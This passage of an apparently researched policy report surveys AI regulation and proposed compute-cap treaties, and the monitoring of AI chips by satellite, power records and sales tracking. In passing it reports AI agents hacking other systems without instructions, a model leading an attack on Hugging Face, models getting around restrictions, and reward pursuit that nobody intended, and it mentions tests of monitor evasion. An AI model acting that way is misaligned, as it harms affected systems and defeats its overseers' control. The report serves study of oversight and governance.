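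A reporting duty also depends on the developer noticing what its agents have done, so LawAI wants California to require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

Ordinary criminal law might fill part of the gap. LawAI sees a respectable argument for applying the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, when a company's AI agents break into other people's systems. Courts would first have to decide what intent the law requires of a company whose software acted without instructions. LawAI urges prosecutors to try the argument and Congress to amend the law to plainly cover developers who are reckless with their agents.

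### The push to override state laws

The American state laws may not last. The Trump administration and many Republicans in Congress want one national standard that would override state laws on AI. They say that start-ups cannot comply with many different sets of rules and that the United States has to stay ahead of China.

Attempts to block state AI laws have so far failed in Congress. The Seattle Medium reported that the Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to sue states with "onerous" AI laws and to withhold certain funds from them. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) lists exceptions for child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the states' own purchases of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state's statute, so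 SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain law unless Congress or a court overturns them.

Later proposals offered some federal regulation in exchange for overriding state AI laws. A House draft of June 2026, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have required developers to publish plans for reducing catastrophic risk and to undergo independent audits. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), it would have overridden state laws on AI models for three years but left alone state laws on how people use AI. In July the two introduced the Frontier Act. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". A Senate draft in September would both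 let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

A federal power to halt development would do more about superintelligence than anything in SB 53, so someone who cares mainly about that danger might accept pre-emption in exchange. But Congress might remove the state laws and then weaken or delay their federal replacement. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that OpenAI had come to support federal rules that build on the state ones, and that Obernolte and Trahan were expected to borrow from the laws of California, Illinois and New York. The state laws have therefore had some influence on federal proposals, regardless of whether their fines are effective.

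By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) doubted that senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

### Two bills and two objections

That same day Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which meant that any one senator could block it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

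The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and said he was still working on his own bill about catastrophic risk.

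Two weeks earlier, the Senate had also blocked a Republican bill. John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted to require developers of advanced AI to install an emergency "kill switch". Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected that the requirement might cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

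These episodes are weak evidence about what the Senate would accept. Senators mostly use unanimous consent for bills that nobody opposes, and we can't tell from a single objection how the other 99 senators would vote. It is reasonable to conclude that Congress is slow even when the heads of AI companies ask for rules. But the episodes are no evidence about whether a licensing law or an enforced halt would work once passed, since nobody has tried either.

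Warner's bill would have been a poor test of that claim anyway. He told Reuters in an interview that talk of human extinction was "over the top", and that he worried about swarms of agents taking over a bank, a water system or a hospital (*'I'm not a doomer'*, The Straits Times). A review before release would also miss any model that a company never intends to release, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

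### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 does address superintelligence, which it would ban permanently. It would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison if they are individuals and what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty" if they are companies. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. The bill has not become law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

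The bill would also ban precursors of superintelligence, much as Hernández recommends. It defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that had even one of the six.

*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill's definition describes AI already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which says that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both capabilities are on the bill's list. A system that automates research is covered whether or not it accelerates anything, though people might dispute whether a given system "greatly"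 accelerates research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. Reason adds that the criminal penalties extend to people who break the law recklessly but unintentionally.

The objection reads the bill's text correctly. The sponsors could reply that the bill is meant to stop today's frontier developers and would pause their work in any case. That answers the complaint about developing new systems, but not the one about the ban on possessing existing ones. A firm with one of today's leading models on its own computers could be breaking the law, whereas even the agreement MIRI drafted would let people keep using the models they have. A definition that specified a measurable level of research automation would be much less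 sweeping, though someone would have to choose the level and devise the test.

Casar may settle for a narrower bill. In November he said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress and might win Republican votes. The current bill would be a poor model, since Reason found that it mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

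### Promises without penalties

For now the federal government relies mostly on companies' consent. An executive order of June 2026 suggests, but does not require, that developers let officials review new models for 30 days before release. By August five Democratic senators were complaining that the administration's handling of new models was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

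On 29 September, the day Cruz stopped Warner's bill, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the signatories say each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training as well as in use, and that keep them from hacking other systems
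- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The second, third and fourth layers could catch failures that a safety team had missed or played down. But Business Standard points out that the accord names no auditor and no common method of testing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no deadline or sanction.

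Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* judges the accord by the standards of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, where its author worked. That committee's agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement. The accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out those words because nobody can show that a company has broken them. The companies use "will" only when they say they will meet regularly to discuss standards. The accord's defenders can point to a line saying that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

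In 2023 Anthropic made a firmer commitment, to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up with them. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public statement against the company cite this decision. SB 53 was in force when Anthropic did this, but it lets a developer rewrite its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

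Any developer that promised to stop alone would face the same competitive pressure, though one company's change of mind does not prove that every pledge will fail. Amodei continued to argue for restraint, and on 12 September 2026 he published an essay urging slower development. WLRN reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Their four companies signed the accord 17 days later, but it contains no provision for any of them to slow down.

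## The rules a global monitoring regime would enforce

The White House accord set no limit on how powerful a model could become. A global regime would need a limit that inspectors could check. The fullest design for such a regime is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Each of its fifteen articles has notes on the reasoning behind it and on earlier treaties with similar provisions. Scher and colleagues describe its numbers as guesses that would need further study.

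The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A ban based on this definition alone would have the flaw that Hernández found in bans defined by outcome. The draft avoids the problem by presuming that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector only has to establish how much compute a developer used and whether the developer had approval.

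### What the draft agreement forbids

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would not need approval.

To get approval, a developer would have to show the regime its training code and data and estimate the compute it needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would each have to agree in writing before training began. They would check that the developer was using only methods on an approved list. The regime could ask for copies of the model during training, and could order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. It could make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

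The draft would set a tighter cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which it defines as any further training of an existing model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them, so the draft lets people keep running these models but forbids large modifications.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Since the dangerous level is also unknown, they set a compute limit a little below what was used to train some strong models of 2025. According to the conference version of their paper, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Setting the limit below these amounts leaves some room for algorithmic progress.

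The draft also limits where people can keep chips. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips would count as a group if they were in the same place, had fast enough connections to each other or worked together on a task. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres would not have to move. The owner of a smaller group might have to move it to a monitored building and use it remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

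### Why the limits fit together

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make a banned training run impractical outside a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 16 of them running at 40% of full speed perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, 10²² FLOP would take about 18 days and 10²⁴ FLOP would take about five years.

The same arithmetic gives these times for larger groups:

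| Number of H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 9½ months |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore complete a run that needed approval in less than three weeks, but a banned one would take about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that lets the chips work faster. Two years is less reassuring, but unless the developer had also found better methods, its model would probably be worse than ones that people could already run legally.

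A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $30 million, could break the ban in a month, so the regime would have to look for fairly small groups of chips. A limit below 16 chips would give more protection, but it would be harder to enforce and would start to affect hobbyists. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that 16 chips is twice the number the book treats as clearly safe. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall to eight.

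The monitoring threshold and the compute cap are less well matched for post-training. Sixteen H100s would reach the cap of 10²³ FLOP in about six months, or ten weeks on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. A patient group could illegally modify an existing model without owning enough chips to require monitoring, and the regime would have to rely on informants or ordinary police work to catch it.

A larger gap is that the draft mainly restricts training, rather than what people do with the models they already have. Scher and colleagues chose this focus because, in August 2025, they did not think existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. That judgment may already be out of date. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that, according to OpenAI, AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Scher and colleagues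 warned that once models could do a substantial part of AI research, a regime would have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive.

### Who would make the decisions

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, such as tracking chips and reviewing training runs. The council could act only if both countries agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Each country would also run its own verification effort, with full access to the technical body's information. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on this, since neither would rely on someone else's analysis.

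The head of the technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This would let the regime respond faster than a legislature, but either government could stop a tighter limit from becoming permanent.

China and the United States would also both have to agree to every challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The draft makes no exception for a suspect that sits on the council, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Doing so would arouse suspicion, and its rival could still use satellites and spies.

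The *If Anyone Builds It* draft has the same limits on training but spreads power more widely. Its council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected for two-year terms. A majority could order a challenge inspection. An international agency would review medium-sized training runs, and a developer could normally go ahead if the agency didn't respond within 30 days.

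Scher and colleagues' version gives up some of this fairness in the hope that the two leading AI powers will join and act quickly. A French university that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and France would have no vote on the rule. Other countries would still have a reason to join, because non-members generally could not buy AI chips.

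### How the halt would begin and end

Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready to sign such an agreement, so they suggest reaching it in stages. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips and issuing a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and tell each other about large training runs in advance. They would then negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used before the ban took effect.

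Inspectors would begin monitoring groups of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the day the agreement took effect. They would reach groups above 1,000 by the tenth day and groups above 100 by the hundredth, but would need about two years to cover everything above 16. This schedule conflicts with the text of the agreement, which gives each country 120 days to find and declare every group above 16 and move it to a monitored facility. A government trying to comply might therefore be in breach for more than a year, which would make it harder to recognise a government that was cheating.

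The halt is meant to be temporary. Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus among researchers that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop the technology cautiously. They might want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first.

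The draft contains no numerical test for any of this and no end date. Because the council amends the agreement by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large groups of chips or let inspectors disable them.

### Higher limits

Campaigners have disagreed widely about where to set the ban. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹, and expected both limits to fall as methods improved. But *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues, would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher.

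Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the limits in four proposals, including one by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button" on AI:

| Proposal | Regulates training above | Bans training above | What the ban would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Models somewhat smaller than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10²⁵ FLOP | DeepSeek-R1, but not the largest runs of 2025 |
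| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Probably every model trained by 2025 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Probably every model trained by 2025 |

A worldwide ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would stop companies from training new models as large as their largest current ones.

A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would hardly affect Anthropic yet. The company has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. Anthropic could have trained any of those models with ten times as much compute and stayed within the limit.

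The higher limit is much easier to enforce. Even 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a regime could focus on very large data centres. Anthony Aguirre argues in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that a global cap would not require intrusive surveillance, because checking it would take the cooperation of only a few large companies. He would also limit an AI system's running speed to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s.

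Aguirre expects these caps to prevent a runaway superintelligence, but says a compute limit is unlikely to stop AI that could seriously disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. He would therefore add licences and strict liability for highly capable, general and autonomous systems. He also concedes that better methods might require a lower limit or make compute a poor guide to danger. If people could lose control of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a regime built around a limit of 10²⁷ would cover only the largest data centres, even though dangerous models could be trained in smaller ones.

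### Agreements without a compute cap

The United States and China could limit their agreement to announcing large training runs in advance. Neither would have to give up a model it wanted to build, and each would be less likely to mistake a sudden advance by the other for preparation for an attack. Either government could object to a worrying run before it started, but it would have no right to stop the run. It would also know only about the runs its rival declared, unless it could find the others itself.

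OpenAI has suggested a limit based on what models can do, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that developers kept out of its training, and a lower score is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss. Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and 0.80 means about 45%.

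On OpenAI's test, the model behind the original ChatGPT had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says models below 0.8 have shown "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. According to The Free Press Journal, he expects further abilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

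The advantage of a cap on loss is that better training methods would not weaken it. A developer that learned to reach a loss of 0.7 with a tenth of the compute could stay under a cap on FLOP but would still have to stop at a cap on loss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of a shared measure but objected that loss reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well.

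A limit on loss alone could have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 while allowing its more capable o3. IT之家 reports that GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on the general capability index that Anthropic uses. The later o3 scored 149 with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

Kaplan also expects developers to find ways to manipulate the measure. A limit might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue rewards in ways nobody intended. He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether those models can evade monitoring, and external auditors working inside the companies. He also suggests that companies wait before using a new model internally, so that they do not immediately use it to develop its successor.

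These are strong objections to using loss as the only limit, but Pachocki proposed using other measurements too. Comparing different companies' models may be harder. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data, so their scores are not directly comparable. A common test that scored predictions per character would help, though developers might train their models on similar text to raise their scores.

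The proposal also leaves open what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes. An auditor could test the models a company handed over, but not models trained in secret. A government would still have to track the chips to rule out secret models.

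### The three tasks of a hardware-based regime

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under the regime's control. From this they derive three tasks:

- finding the chips that already exist outside the regime
- tracking new chips from the factory, so that they all end up in monitored facilities
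- making sure that nobody uses the monitored chips for something the agreement forbids

The regime's tasks correspond to the ways someone could get enough compute for a banned run. A developer could hide chips it already had, divert new ones before they reached a monitored building, or misuse chips that inspectors were already watching. Failing to prevent any one of these could be enough to defeat the regime.

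Tracking new chips would also make it easier to find hidden ones. If the regime tracked every new chip, hidden clusters could not grow or replace worn-out hardware, and inspectors would mainly have to find the chips that owners had failed to declare at the start. Otherwise, inspectors would also have to keep searching for newly diverted chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and found that most attention had gone to preventing the misuse of monitored chips. They think finding hidden chips is the task most likely to become impossible as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

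## Finding existing AI chips and tracking new ones

A monitoring regime would begin by requiring owners to declare their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under control this way. That is plausible because a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Those companies could hardly deny owning data centres they have described to their investors. Chips that another owner or a government had decided not to declare would be harder to find.

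### Sales records

Inspectors could compare what owners declare with what manufacturers sold. Epoch AI has tried something similar using company statements, financial disclosures and analysts' research. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

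Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But sales records don't show where a chip is after it has been sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia took an inventory of Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went, and all of them would still be listed as Megaspeed's in a record of sales.

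It is harder to find out where chips are installed than who bought them. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the 20.2 million chips to particular facilities. It was looking for large sites and relied on public information, so a government that could question owners would do better. Even so, some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports or existing databases, according to Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. The article adds that the many sites below 100 megawatts (MW) could together hold a significant amount of AI compute.

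### Satellite images and power records

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. Epoch AI used this to study a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. As Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains, analysts counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much heat they could remove, and from that estimated the electricity used inside. They then compared the estimate with the capacity of the site's electrical substation and backup generators.

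The images also showed when each building began operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes coloured streaks over the cooling towers in June 2025, which meant the fans were turning. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with chips equivalent to an estimated 81,000 H100s, drawing 170 MW.

This was easier than finding a secret site, because Huawei had announced the project and the analysts knew where to look. The images also could not show what was inside the buildings. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between selling a chip and installing it.

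Smaller sites are harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten say a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where such equipment would look odd. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary commercial air conditioning.

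The evidence for a detection limit near 10 MW is thin, because it comes from a single test of a program by Joshua Clymer for detecting data centres in satellite images. The program detected every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. They also stress that these results assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, they think a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

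The limit also depends on electricity rather than computing power, so it will shift as chips improve. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation. A 10 MW building full of them would hold far more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's chips are easier to spot because they use more electricity for the same computing power. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice the figure that Koopmanschap and Barten use for H100s.

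Electricity records can also help locate data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady demand, so the records can only suggest where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit that many sites. The same estimate put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000, but millions of ordinary American businesses also use power on that scale.

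Electricity records help only if the utility hands them over, and they would not show a site that generated its own power. They are still useful alongside satellite images because the two methods fail for different reasons. A data centre that looks like a warehouse from above may use far more electricity than a warehouse would.

### Informants and inspectors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies for finding hidden data centres. These human and intelligence sources need little new technology, and states have used them for other agreements. But they become less reliable as the group keeping the secret gets smaller and more loyal. Building a site for 100,000 chips takes many construction workers, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk,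 while a few people could run 100 chips.

Money might persuade some insiders to come forward. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act and sent it to the House of Representatives. The bill would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that it would also protect them from retaliation by employers. David Peters, the US official in charge of enforcing export controls, has suggested penalties starting at four times the value of an illegal sale. If the government collected such a penalty on $30 million of chips, the price of about 1,000 H100s, the informant could receive between $12 million and $36 million. That might tempt an employee of a smuggling company, but someone who exposed a government's own secret project would face much greater danger, and no American law could protect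 them at home.

Physical inspection is the simplest method once inspectors know where to go. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors visiting a data centre, counting its chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They say this could begin immediately if governments allowed access. Inspections would need far more people than the United States now employs for similar work. A lawmaker said at a congressional hearing in February 2026 that only 11 American officers were checking on exported goods overseas, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*.

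### How small a hidden cluster would matter

Whether these methods are good enough depends mostly on the computing limit they have to enforce. Satellites would probably miss a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, but they would probably find a cluster of 10,000, which would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach each proposed limit in one year. It assumes that each chip runs at 40% of full speed, costs $30,000 and accounts for about one kilowatt of the site's power.

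| Training banned above | H100s needed to get there in a year | Cost of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | $2.4 million | 0.08 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | $24 million | 0.8 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | $240 million | 8 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | $2.4 billion | 80 MW |

Satellites would have a good chance of finding the 80 MW site. The 8 MW site is close to the smallest that Clymer's program could recognise, and the 0.08 MW site would fit in a shipping container. A regime enforcing the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues would have to rely on records and informants to find the smallest clusters that could break it.

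Even the higher limits are less safe than the table suggests. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of distributed training will let data centres in different places work as one. Ten buildings, each with 8,000 H100s and using less than 10 MW, could then reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about a year. The project would need ten sets of staff and a very large purchase of chips, so informants and sales records might still expose it. Distributed training is one reason they would rather track chips than search for data centres. Another is that relatively few companies make the chips.

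### Following chips from the factory

Until a regime starts tracking new chips, the stock it has to find will keep growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about as much computing power as the world had at the end of 2025. Starting a registry a year late could therefore roughly double the computing power that inspectors have to account for.

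An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die is a piece of silicon that does the calculations. High-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory dies, supplies it with data. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic dies, using ASML's machines. It also does most of the advanced packaging, which involves mounting the logic and memory side by side and connecting them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers of high-bandwidth memory.

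Inspectors can count components and finished chips at several points in production. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, contains two logic dies and eight stacks of memory. If a packaging plant received eight million stacks for Blackwells, inspectors would expect it to produce about a million chips, minus any that failed, and would ask it to explain a large shortfall.

Koopmanschap and Barten would have the regime track each chip through fabrication, testing and packaging until it is installed in a monitored data centre. The regime would normally bar chips and the machines that make them from going anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory it could not track. If tracking failed altogether, governments could stop production of new AI chips by closing only a few factories. They consider this sufficient with today's supply chain, but they assess only whether it is technically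 possible, and closing TSMC's most advanced production lines would do enormous damage to some of the world's most valuable companies.

### What smuggling reveals

American export controls are the closest thing so far to a test of chip tracking, and they have not stopped large-scale smuggling of restricted chips to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute. Its 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

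Epoch AI reached that number by combining two calculations. For the first, it took the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each probably sold. The central estimates, about 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close. However, the first depends heavily on a guess that investigators had uncovered about a quarter of the diverted chips. Epoch AI based that guess partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud.

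A newer estimate is higher. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, puts the restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware calculates that this could be 1.5 million chips if all were recent B200s, or about 2.1 million if all were older H200s. SemiAnalysis has not published the number of chips or the mix of models.

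Trade records show only a small part of chip smuggling. The American nonprofit C4ADS examined shipments from 2022 to 2025 and found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips following suspicious routes through Southeast Asia and India, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. American prosecutors allege that people linked to Supermicro, a server manufacturer, sent $2.5 billion of servers to a single company in Southeast Asia. They say that at least $510 million of these servers reached China and that the defendants deceived the auditors who came to check.

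Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal discrepancies. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A regime with access to both countries' customs data could routinely check for such discrepancies.

A global regime may be more promising than the smuggling record makes it look. The United States has enforced its rules with few overseas inspectors, and selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China. If China joined an agreement, its police could question the dealers and buyers. But a regime based on a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have much less room for error. The 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's central estimate are more than 8,000 times the number needed to exceed that limit within a year.

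### Checking where a chip is

A registry shows where a chip is supposed to be. A server could check that the chip is still there, without an inspector's visit, by sending it a message and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the message and answer take 5 milliseconds to travel there and back, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. Somebody could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. Several servers in different places could narrow down the location.

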